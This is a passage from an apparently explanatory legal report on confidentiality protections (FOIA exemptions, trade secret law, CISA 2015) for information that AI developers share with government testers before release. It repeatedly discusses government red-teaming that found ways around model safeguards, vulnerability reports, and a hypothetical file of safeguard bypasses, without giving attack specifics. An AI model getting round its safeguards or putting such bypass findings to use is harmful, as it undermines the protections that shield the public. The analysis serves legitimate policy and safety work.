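# Confidentiality and legal protection for information shared in pre-release AI consultations

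## What developers tell governments before release, and how it can get out

In a pre-release consultation, a developer gives a government access to an AI model, test results or plans before the model is released. Some developers do this voluntarily, and others do it because a law requires it. The practice grew up around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The usual government partners are two testing bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI, the work is meant to show governments what risks the systems carry and to help developers secure them.

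Pre-release consultations work only if developers share information they would rather keep private, and no single American law protects that information. A developer has to rely on a combination of a 1966 public-records statute, a 2015 cybersecurity statute, antitrust laws, the secrecy provisions of newer AI laws, and whatever the testing agency has promised by contract. Gaps in this protection matter most when participation is voluntary, because a developer that doesn't trust the protection can decline to take part.

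Pre-release sharing with the government is optional in the United States, at least formally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September 2026 that the Trump administration had reviewed the company's Astra model before release, although nothing required OpenAI to allow it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. In Britain that same month, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

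### What passes in a consultation

Most of the work starts with access to the model itself. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, because testers want to know what a model can do as well as what its safeguards allow. Evaluators from across the government may take part, so people outside CAISI may also see the results.

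Developers give governments technical documents along with the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave government testers: prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, details of how those safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, the details of its content rules, and live scores from the classifiers that screen for harmful requests. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar material, including internal guidance on biological misuse and the written-out reasoning of its internal safety monitors. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI used this access to find failures that an outsider without it would have had much more trouble finding, so anyone who stole the material would presumably gain the same advantage.

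The testers also produce information of their own. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards yielded more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and CAISI found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Hazard findings like these are information about a danger that a model poses, such as a way around its safeguards, or one that it reveals, such as a flaw it finds in someone else's software. Software flaws of this kind caused enough concern by 2026 that Executive Order 14409, the June order behind the federal review framework, required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for them.

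More recently, developers have also shared release plans and customer lists. Before launching GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI presented its plans and the models' capabilities to the government, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a small group of customers, and Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, quotes the company as saying it had told the government which partners were participating. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) noted that there were about 20 partners and that OpenAI did not name any publicly. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned the company against going ahead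 without sign-off from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relays reporting by The Information.

### Trade secrets and hazard findings

Companies tend to turn first to trade secret law to protect what they have told a government. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, shows that this definition can cover model weights (the parameters a model learns in training), architecture, training data, research ideas, business strategy, and even knowledge of what does not work. The mere fact that a developer has achieved some capability could qualify, if the developer guards that fact and a competitor would profit from learning it.

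Hazard findings fit the definition badly, some worse than others. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used web server, the developer may keep it strictly secret, which satisfies half the test. But the secrecy protects the people who run the server and gives the developer no advantage over its competitors. Unpatched flaws can be sold, so the information does have a market value. But a developer that reports the flaw so that someone will fix it is trying to eliminate that value, so it would be odd for the developer to claim the information as a business asset.

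It is harder to say whether a way past the model's own safeguards is a trade secret. Publishing it would embarrass the developer and might drive away customers, but the harm would come from what the public learned about the product, and it is not obvious that a rival gains a competitive edge from knowing how to break someone else's filter. Test results are harder still to classify. They can reveal a capability, and Hattingh points out that a novel and efficient testing procedure may itself be a trade secret, so a lawyer could often protect a test's method more easily than the danger it uncovered.

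A company can still claim that the information is a trade secret. Hattingh objects that several state AI bills let developers redact whatever they consider a trade secret and give no one a procedure to contest it, so a merely arguable claim prevails by default. In a lawsuit over government records, an opponent can challenge the claim, so the trade secret label is weakest where a developer with a dangerous finding most needs it. Some other legal grounds for secrecy require only that the information be commercial and confidential.

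### Five routes to harm

The most direct way for this information to get out is a public records request. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies in September 2026 for records of the White House's review framework, including which companies take part (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's narrowed request covers the documents that identify "trusted partners", the organizations chosen for early access. FOIA's exemptions can protect information from these requests, as can other statutes that put particular information outside FOIA's reach.

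Information can also get out without anyone requesting it, through leaks or theft. On August 4, 2026, White House officials privately explained the framework to AI companies, and within two days the press had reported its treatment of open models, citing unnamed people "familiar with the matter", as in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That leak concerned policy, but a file of working attacks on a model's safeguards could leak the same way. The protection against leaks and theft is criminal law. Computer-crime statutes cover outside thieves, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal personnel to disclose trade secrets or confidential information without authorization. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, a law firm's note, stresses that the Act covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", so a later transparency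 statute could authorize the disclosure a company feared. Prosecution also comes only after the information is out.

A regulator can harm a developer by acting on what it learns, even if it discloses nothing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release, and Anthropic took both offline for every customer. Ma (2026), writing in *Fortune*, traces the order to a piece of research on the models. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, and called that workaround narrow. Paubox reported that the department later lifted the controls.

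The episode is an imperfect example because, as the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) notes, the finding reportedly reached the government from Amazon, not from the developer. It still shows how much can follow from a single finding about a safeguard. Prior consultation did not spare Anthropic, which had reportedly worked with officials on Fable's flaws beforehand. The Decoder adds that the officials raised no objection to the planned release. Secrecy rules do not stop an agency from acting on what it receives. Preventing that takes a statute or contract that limits the purposes for which the agency may use the information.

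Information shared with a government can also come out in private lawsuits. During discovery, a stage of an American civil case, each side can compel the other to produce relevant documents and can subpoena outsiders for theirs. If attackers broke into a hospital's systems through a software flaw that an AI developer had known about for weeks, the hospital's lawyers would want to know when the developer learned of it, and they could find out from a dated report to CAISI. They might find the same information in the developer's internal records, but the consultation can still increase the developer's exposure, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company gives up privilege over a legal analysis by voluntarily showing it to an agency. A FOIA exemption would not help, since it covers what an agency must release to the public, not what a litigant can demand from the company. Protection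 comes from the rules on privilege, court orders that restrict who may see a document, and any safe harbor that a legislature has enacted, meaning a rule that conduct meeting set conditions creates no liability.

Conversations between competitors can create antitrust risk even if nothing leaks. Safety work tends to bring competitors together, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the firms due at the August 4 meeting. When Anthropic built a filter for nuclear-weapons queries with a US government agency, it said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. Discussing release dates or customers, or promising to hold a product back, is closer to the conduct antitrust law is meant to prevent than sharing a filter, which seems harmless. A rival or customer who lost out could sue. Courts judge many such exchanges under the rule of reason,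 which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, and a few statutes exempt particular kinds of sharing.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to publish an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. A month before release it gives CAISI five things:

- (a) an unpatched flaw that the model found in other firms' software;
- (b) a way past the model's safeguards;
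- (c) the result of a test of whether the model could help someone misuse biology;
- (d) its training method and the planned release date;
- (e) a list of defenders, such as hospitals and software makers, that it proposes for early access.

Competitors would be most interested in (d). Attackers would want (a) and (b), and perhaps (e), which would show who will be repairing systems first. A regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer would look first at (b) and (c).

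The White House framework covered only closed models, whose weights stay with the company, so a developer of an open model would have to make its own arrangements with CAISI. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that open models were excluded "at least for now".

### What open release changes

The weights of an open-weight model stop being secret on release day. Hattingh counts weights among an AI company's core trade secrets, but information that is already public fails the first requirement of the definition, and the developer cannot make it secret again. The release date in (d) also stops being secret that day. The training method in (d) can remain a trade secret for years, because developers of open-weight models do not have to publish their training data, full code or training process, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

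Items (a) to (c) have a different timescale when a model's weights are released, because nobody can recall the model. The maker of a closed model runs it on its own computers and can change it or switch it off. OpenAI closed the two holes in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone when the export order arrived. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, their copies keep working unchanged. The developer can publish a corrected version, but only those who want it will install it.

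So the bypass in (b) stays usable on every existing copy. It probably matters little to skilled users, since anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but a written recipe helps everyone else. The result in (c) is more sensitive the more detail it includes. A malicious reader can learn little from a bare score, but could use an account of which tasks the model helped with to decide what to try on a machine where the developer cannot watch for misuse.

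The flaw in (a) is the only item that can still be fixed, and the firms whose software contains it have to do the fixing. Their deadline is the model's open release. Until then, only the developer and a few testers have the model that found the flaw, but afterwards anyone can run it on the same software and may well find the flaw again. Keeping (a) out of a FOIA disclosure therefore matters a great deal in the weeks before the model is released, and steadily less as firms patch the flaw or others rediscover it.

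The list in (e) loses much of its purpose on release day, when the defenders' head start ends, although the names on it may stay commercially sensitive. Once a developer has given its model away, it has less commercial reason to keep findings (a) to (c) secret, but the public's reason for keeping them secret is as strong as before. A legal rule that protects information because disclosure would cost its owner money therefore fits these findings poorly.

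## Freedom of information law and trade secrets, 1966 to 2019

Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 with nine exemptions. Companies rely mostly on Exemption 4, which protects business information. Courts disagreed for decades about what "confidential" means in that exemption, until the Supreme Court settled most of the question in 2019, largely in companies' favor. The ruling helps AI developers that want to protect their training methods or business plans. It is less useful for protecting hazard findings, and it may not cover the results of tests that the government ran itself.

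### From request to court

A requester writes to an agency and describes the records closely enough for staff to find them. The procedure after that varies a little by agency. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, published its version as a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). Under that proposal, the office searches its existing records and does not have to create new ones. It tries to answer within 20 working days but can take longer if it has to collect a large volume of records or consult another agency. If a record is only partly exempt, the office releases the parts it can reasonably separate and marks what it has cut. If it refuses a request, it normally has to name the exemption and estimate how much it is withholding, and the requester then has 90 days to appeal.

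The 20-day limit does little to speed up responses at an office with a long queue. From April to June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) received 13 requests, processed 110 and still had a backlog of 144. Requests for records from a pre-release consultation would probably take longer than most, because the proposed rule puts requests that need a company's views on the slowest track.

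A requester who loses the appeal, or who gets no answer in time, can sue in federal court. The judge decides afresh whether the exemption applies, and the agency must prove that it does. Since the requester cannot see the records, the agency usually files a Vaughn index (named after the 1973 case *Vaughn v. Rosen*), which describes each withheld record and gives the exemption claimed for it. Officials back the index with sworn statements, and the judge can read the records in private.

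For example, after two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, and Boeing reworked the plane. A passengers' group, Flyers Rights, asked for the documents behind the FAA's decision to let it fly again. The agency found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them under Exemption 4. Flyers Rights sued, but Judge Tatel's opinion for the appeals court in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) upheld the agency on every point.

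One of those points was whether the FAA could have released more by separating out Boeing's secrets. Courts presume that an agency has released what it reasonably could, and Tatel held that the group had offered no evidence to the contrary. An FAA official had sworn that separating the material further would leave only meaningless fragments. A Boeing paralegal added that even the tables of contents would show how the company gets its aircraft certified. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a file on its safeguards.

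### Dangerous information has no exemption of its own

FOIA does not exempt information simply because it is dangerous. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold records that might help someone do harm. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about the Navy's refusal to release maps and data on explosives stored at a base in Washington State. An agency that wants to withhold a working attack on an AI model must therefore use an exemption that Congress wrote for another purpose.

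Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy. It could apply to the most serious findings. It is easier to use for a report that government testers wrote than for a company's own files, because the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. But classification makes a finding harder to act on, because the engineers who have to fix the problem may not have the security clearances to read it.

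Exemption 3 applies when another federal law requires or permits an agency to withhold particular information. Lawyers call such a law an Exemption 3 statute, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) is one. This is the most predictable kind of protection because the judge mainly has to decide whether the other law covers the record, and nobody has to prove that the information is commercial.

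Exemption 5 protects an agency's internal deliberations and other internal material that would be privileged in a lawsuit. It would cover officials' draft advice on whether to object to a model's release. It generally would not cover submissions from a company with its own interests at stake, and agencies usually have to separate out and release plain facts, which include most test scores. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, Exemption 5 also includes a qualified privilege for sensitive commercial information that the government itself generates. The Supreme Court recognized this privilege in 1979, at least for information generated in the process of awarding a contract. Extending the privilege to pre-release model testing would require a new ruling.

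### What counts as business information

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person, if the information is privileged or confidential.

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in ordinary trade secret law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, requires a direct link between the information and the process of making a product. In 2001 it refused to treat facts about airbags as trade secrets because they described the airbags' features and performance rather than how manufacturers made them. By the same reasoning, a model's training recipe could be a trade secret under FOIA but its score on a hacking test could not, though Hattingh's broader definition might cover both.

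Most disputes therefore concern the larger category of commercial information, and courts read "commercial" broadly. The best precedent for AI hazard findings is a nuclear power case in which a nonprofit made up of utility companies had given health and safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the reports were commercial because their release could materially affect the utilities' fortunes.

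Other rulings collected by the Department of Justice are less helpful. A Washington district court held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. In 2021 a New York court refused to treat the design of Volkswagen's compliance program as commercial, although a Washington court had accepted a similar claim about another company in 2018. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that showing disclosure would have commercial consequences is not enough. A developer would probably lose if it argued that a safeguard bypass was commercial because publication would embarrass the company. It would do better to argue that the bypass reveals how its product works.

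Exemption 4 also covers "privileged" information, such as a lawyer's advice. This part of the exemption has had a small role, but it could matter for a developer that sends an agency its lawyers' analysis of a risk. In 1996, a Missouri district court held that a company kept its attorney-client privilege after showing documents to an agency. Most federal appeals courts apply a less generous rule in private lawsuits. In 1987, a court accepted a privilege for a company's critical self-evaluation.

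### What "confidential" has meant

FOIA does not define "confidential", and for forty-five years the leading definition came from a D.C. Circuit decision. ELR's *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Morton* (1974), a summary of the decision, explains that a conservation group wanted audits and financial statements of the companies that ran concessions in the national parks. The court held that information was confidential if its release would either impair the government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future or cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position.

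Under the impairment test, a judge had to decide whether companies would stop talking to the government if it disclosed what they said. This is also the main worry about pre-release consultations. The theory that confidentiality encourages companies to share information was official policy for a long time. The 2009 edition of the Department of Justice's guide held that the very existence of Exemption 4 encourages companies to volunteer useful information. The department's training slides, *Exemption 4*, make a similar point.

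In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the case over the nuclear safety reports, the full D.C. Circuit limited the 1974 test to information that companies were required to provide. The court would protect volunteered information if the company did not customarily release it to the public. This rule would suit most American pre-release consultations, since developers are formally free to refuse them. It would also avoid disputes over how much competitive harm disclosing a hazard finding could cause.

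The Supreme Court replaced the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. The department lost in the trial court and declined to appeal. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's article *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), a grocers' trade association then intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court. An agency can therefore stop defending the confidentiality of a company's information while the company still wants it withheld.

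The Court found no support for a competitive-harm requirement in the statute's text or in dictionaries from 1966, when "confidential" meant private or secret. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner must always have kept the information private, but the Court did not decide whether the government must also have given an assurance. It didn't need to, because the department's regulations had long promised the stores secrecy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would have required a showing of "genuine harm", according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

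Lower courts have not agreed on whether the law requires an assurance of secrecy. Judges in the Washington district court have treated a missing assurance as one factor to weigh. Others have assumed that an assurance is required and then found one, which can be implied from an agency's usual practice. Claims of confidentiality failed most clearly where an agency had said it would publish the information. A California court went further and held that a loan form's references to FOIA and the Privacy Act warned applicants of possible disclosure, so they had no assurance of secrecy. Under that reasoning, a standard FOIA notice in the paperwork for a model test could weaken the developer's claim of confidentiality.

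General promises of openness do less to weaken a claim of confidentiality. The FAA had promised Congress transparency about the 737 MAX, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Tatel held that neither promise was an explicit statement that the FAA would release Boeing's documents. This part of the ruling is useful to AI companies and their regulators, who often make similar promises.

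A developer also has to prove that it keeps the information private. Judges look at whether it limits internal access, marks the documents, requires confidentiality agreements and has already published the same facts elsewhere. They want specific, sworn statements on these points. The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a government claim in 2021 because nearly all of the evidence was hearsay. If a developer describes a danger in the safety report it publishes with a model, it can no longer claim secrecy for the details disclosed there.

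Some scholars think the exemption has become too wide. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, points out that company records can show the public serious safety risks and whether agencies are doing their jobs. In its example, the 737 MAX, outsiders could not read the documents behind the plane's return to service even though Boeing had admitted misleading the FAA about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. The objection also applies to AI testing, where the records that expose a weakness in a model may be the only evidence that officials knew about it and approved the release.

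### The foreseeable-harm rule

Another part of the statute still contains a harm test. In 2016 Congress barred agencies from withholding exempt information unless they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or another law prohibits disclosure. This test became much more important for business records after *Argus Leader*, because an agency could now prove that information was "confidential" and still lose the case for failing to show harm.

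Courts disagree about what harm an agency must show. In the Washington district court, an agency has to explain how release would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects, for instance by damaging the submitter's business and so discouraging others from sharing similar information. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in 2022 that the exemption protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so harm to those interests is enough. In 2019, a district court in northern California held that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, and that any disclosure of private information would cause it. The court declined to revive, in effect, the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court had just rejected.

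Judges have accepted fairly ordinary evidence of foreseeable harm. One found that releasing a monitor's report on a bank would foreseeably cause harm, because the report described how the bank detects financial crime and disclosure might make other companies less cooperative. But in 2022 another judge thought it was reasonable to fear that a company would be less candid, and still refused to rule for the agency because its account of competitive harm was too vague.

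This rule fits hazard findings poorly. The best reason to withhold an unpatched software flaw is that criminals would use it to harm the public, but the Second Circuit's version of the rule concerns harm to the submitter. An agency would have to explain how the attack would also cost the developer money, perhaps through lost customers, or argue that publication would make developers less willing to report the next flaw. The second argument is probably the better one in Washington, but it needs evidence, which is harder to supply when a developer has publicly committed to sharing its findings whatever happens.

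### When the government runs the test

Exemption 4 covers commercial information only if an agency obtained it "from a person", meaning someone outside the federal government. Companies and foreign government agencies count, so a test report that UK AISI passed to CAISI could meet this requirement, but a report that CAISI produced on its own might not.

The most worrying case is *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), in which government staff had tested hearing aids using their own expertise and equipment. The court in New York held that the agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, so Exemption 4 did not cover the test data. A CAISI evaluation can work in much the same way. The developer provides the model, and government staff write the prompts, run the tests and score the answers.

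A developer would reply by citing *Lion Raisins v. USDA* (2004), in which Agriculture Department inspectors had visited a raisin company's plant and recorded the weight, color, size, sugar content and moisture of its fruit. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, treated those observations as information obtained from the company. Measuring raisins does not seem deeply different from measuring hearing aids. One possible distinction is that the inspectors recorded facts they could learn only inside the plant, whereas anyone could buy a hearing aid and test it. On this view, an unreleased model looks more like the raisins, because the public cannot run the same test.

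That seems the better argument for an unreleased model, and an appeals court decision supports it, while the hearing-aid ruling came from a single trial judge. Neither decision binds the courts in Washington, however, and the Department of Justice's discussion of the issue cites no case about an AI model.

Developers have a stronger claim to confidentiality when a government document repeats or reveals what they told the agency. The D.C. Circuit held in *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States* (1979) that an agency could redact its own audit report to protect a contractor's data. Later courts extended this protection to a ratio that officials calculated from employers' figures, and to government research that "piggybacked" on a company's data so heavily that it was not truly independent.

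Flyers Rights tried to limit this line of cases by arguing that Exemption 4 should protect an agency's document only where it repeats or summarizes a company's information, and not the agency's own analysis. Tatel rejected that limit because it appears nowhere in the statute. Exemption 4 covers an agency's words if releasing them would reveal the company's confidential information, and the FAA had shown that releasing its comments on Boeing's submissions would do so. He added that agencies can often release at least part of such comments and must explain why when they can't.

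This means that the more a developer tells AI testers, the better Exemption 4 may protect what the testers write. Suppose CAISI studies a developer's internal description of its safeguards and writes a report on how to get past them. The agency could withhold the parts that would reveal the developer's design. The developer would have a weaker claim to protection if the same testers found the same bypass by prompting the model without inside information. Its claim would be weaker still for a bare table of scores, which the agency could release without disclosing anything the developer had said. Congress has closed part of this gap in protection for results made under certain research agreements.

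### How a developer can fight a release

The first protection is Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in June 1987 and which requires agencies to notify companies before releasing information that may be confidential. For example, under the cyber director's proposed rule in the Federal Register, a company marks the sensitive parts of its submission, and the marks last ten years unless it justifies a longer period. When someone requests the material, the director's office notifies the company and gives it a reasonable time to object in detail. If the office decides to release the material anyway, it has to answer each objection and tell the company the disclosure date.

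This procedure has gaps that could leave a careless developer unprotected. Under the proposed rule, a developer that does not respond is treated as having no objection to release. The office might give no warning before releasing an unmarked document unless it has substantial reason to expect competitive harm. The objection letter can also become subject to a FOIA request, so it should not explain the dangerous finding too clearly. The rule defines confidential commercial information as records that a company provided to the government. A report written by government testers does not obviously fit that definition, so the developer it covers might not learn of its release before the public does.

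A company warned of a planned disclosure can sue to stop it, in what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit. The Department of Justice's *OIP Guidance* explains that the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies may bring these suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. The Court also held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to. A developer therefore can't win merely by showing that Exemption 4 applies. It must show that another law forbids the release or that the agency reached its decision improperly, and the judge normally reviews that decision on the agency's own record.

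The Trade Secrets Act often prohibits officials from releasing information that Exemption 4 only permits agencies to withhold. An official who breaks it can face up to a year in prison and loses the job. Under *Chrysler*, companies cannot sue under the Act directly, but they can rely on it in a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act. Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the Act covers at least everything Exemption 4 covers. In effect, an agency that could withhold information under the exemption had to do so, unless another law authorized the release.

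In *Argus Leader*, the Court widened Exemption 4, but it's not clear whether the Trade Secrets Act widened with it. The Ninth Circuit noted the question in 2022 but did not resolve it. The answer also affects the foreseeable-harm rule, which an agency can satisfy by showing that another law prohibits disclosure. If the Trade Secrets Act still covers everything in Exemption 4, an agency relying on that exemption might never need to prove harm. In a 2020 case about drug records, a New York judge avoided the question by finding enough harm to satisfy the rule.

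The Trade Secrets Act does not protect material that falls outside Exemption 4. According to a House committee report from the 1970s, FOIA itself authorizes the release of such material, and the Act forbids only unauthorized releases. A developer that lost the argument about who produced a test result would therefore lose the criminal statute's protection too.

As a last resort, a company can seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of pesticide data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, so disclosing them can be a taking for which the Constitution requires compensation. But the claim depended on what the government had promised. Monsanto could expect secrecy for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality,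 but not for data it submitted after Congress rewrote the law to specify when the agency could disclose. Baker Botts concludes that companies should not assume protection without an explicit assurance or a statute.

A takings claim does little to protect hazard findings. It compensates the owner after the secret is out, when attackers may already be using it. The owner must also show that the government took its property, which would be difficult for a developer that finds a flaw in someone else's web server.

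### What the exemptions do not stop

A FOIA exemption allows an agency to refuse a request from the public, but the statute expressly provides that exemptions do not authorize withholding records from Congress. A committee could ask CAISI for its file on a model and publish what it received. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they disclose in a committee hearing.

An exemption also does not keep information inside the agency that first received it. Officials can pass a report to colleagues elsewhere in government, and FOIA procedure can spread it further. Under the cyber director's proposed rule, the office should typically consult other agencies with an interest in a record before deciding whether to release it. Exemption 4 would not keep a CAISI report from the Commerce Department officials who run export controls, which the department used against Anthropic's models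 in June 2026.

The exemptions also do not protect information from leaks or from discovery in a lawsuit, even when a party seeks the government's own records. The Trade Secrets Act may deter an official from leaking information, but only if the Act covers it.

### The five items

The strength of these protections varies a lot across the five items that the imagined developer gave CAISI.

The unpatched flaw in other firms' software, item (a), fits Exemption 4 poorly. It isn't part of how the developer makes its product, so it is not a trade secret under FOIA. It might count as commercial information about the software makers, because the D.C. Circuit allows Exemption 4 to cover facts about a company other than the one that supplied them. But the test in *Argus Leader* is whether the "owner" keeps the information private, and the makers may not even know about the flaw yet. Disclosure would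 also mainly harm the makers and their customers. Classification or an Exemption 3 statute would be safer. Delay may also help, since the makers may have fixed the flaw by the time an agency with a long backlog answers a request.

The bypass in (b) has a better chance of being withheld. The developer found it, kept it secret and can argue that it reveals the inner workings of a commercial product. A sworn statement about the customers the developer would lose if it were disclosed could meet the foreseeable-harm rule. If CAISI's testers discovered the bypass themselves, whether it could be withheld would depend on how much they had relied on the developer's documents.

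The biological test result in (c) came from the developer, so CAISI obtained it from a person. The developer could describe it as unpublished research on a product it intends to sell, though a judge might still question whether a measure of danger is commercial. If CAISI then repeated the test and recorded its own score, the hearing-aid problem would arise. CAISI could have to disclose its score in response to a request while the developer's stayed secret, even though the two might be nearly the same.

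The training method in (d) has the strongest claim to protection of the five, as either a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The planned release date should also qualify until the developer announces it, though this is somewhat less certain if officials and the developer settle the date together. In 2002 a Washington court ruled that a royalty rate was "obtained from a person" because the company had to supply the underlying information, but in 2016 a New York court held that contract terms negotiated with the government were not. A developer would therefore want to file its own proposal, marked confidential, before negotiations begin.

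Courts have ruled both ways on lists of names, so (e) is uncertain. In 2015 a Washington court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security program. It reasoned that disclosure could affect the companies commercially and that they had supplied the names themselves. But the D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision that information must be commercial in itself concerned the names of government contractors, and the court found that the agency had not explained what was commercial about those names. Including nonprofit hospitals on the list would not rule out protection, since nonprofits can also have commercial information. If the government had chosen the partners, it would be harder to argue that the list came from the developer. The 2026 lawsuit over the White House framework seeks names of this kind.

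Publishing the weights weakens the claim to secrecy further. Anyone could then download the model and run the same test, so the developer could no longer distinguish a government test of its model from the tests on the hearing aids. A score that CAISI recorded before release might keep whatever protection it had at the time, but judges would have little reason to protect scores from tests CAISI ran after release.

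## Cybersecurity information sharing laws, 2002 to 2015

Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial interests, so it is poorly suited to a finding that mainly endangers other people. Congress has also passed two statutes that protect information because it concerns security. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers weaknesses in the systems the country most depends on, and CISA 2015 covers attacks on computer systems and the vulnerabilities that make them possible. Both exempt information from disclosure under FOIA without requiring proof that it is commercial. But Congress wrote them with human hackers and terrorists in mind, and much of what AI developers tell CAISI falls outside both.

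### The 2002 Act

In 1996, President Clinton set up a commission to study critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would debilitate the country. The commission noted that the owners of these systems were reluctant to share confidential business information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. One proposed remedy was a new FOIA exemption. In 2002, President Bush's proposal for the Department of Homeland Security exempted only information about vulnerabilities. A select committee widened the exemption and added other protections that industry wanted, including one against the use of the information in civil suits (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

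The resulting Act protects "critical infrastructure information" that a company volunteers to the department. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), the information must not customarily be public and must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or a "protected system". It can describe an attack, a weakness, the results of security testing, or an operational problem and its repair. A software program can be a protected system if critical infrastructure depends on it, so information about a flaw in a web server that hospitals run could qualify.

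The company has to claim the protection by marking the document with a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the Act. After an oral briefing, it can send the statement in writing within a reasonable time. The U.S. Code (2024) then exempts the information and the company's identity from FOIA. Officials may use the information only for the Act's purposes, except that they may pass it to criminal investigators, Congress and Congress's auditors. An official who leaks it faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The Act gives the company no right to sue over a violation.

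The Act's unusual feature is its protection in civil suits. If the company submitted the information in good faith, no agency or third party may use it directly in a civil action without the company's written consent. In the earlier example, if the developer had reported to the department the flaw that let attackers into the hospital, the hospital's lawyers could not rely on that report in court. They could still demand the developer's own logs and emails, because the Act does not stop anyone from lawfully obtaining the same information another way.

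The Act's biggest limitation for pre-release consultations is that the U.S. Code lists the Department of Homeland Security as the only covered agency, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. If a developer sends the same file to both departments, the Act protects only the copy sent to Homeland Security.

The Act also excludes information that a company submits as a basis for a licensing or permitting decision, or during regulatory proceedings. American pre-release review is formally optional, so this exclusion should not usually apply. But an opponent could argue that customer-by-customer approval, as with GPT-5.6, is effectively a permit. If Congress made federal approval a condition of release, the 2002 Act would probably no longer protect the information developers filed to get that approval.

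### What CISA 2015 covers

CISA 2015 became law on December 18, 2015, and is codified at 6 U.S.C. 1501 to 1510. Congress set it to expire after about ten years, let it lapse in the autumn of 2025, and has since revived it for short periods. It encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government and with each other, and it protects two kinds of information when they do.

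The main one is the cyber threat indicator. This is information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a statutory list. The items that matter most for AI are:

- a security vulnerability;
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability;
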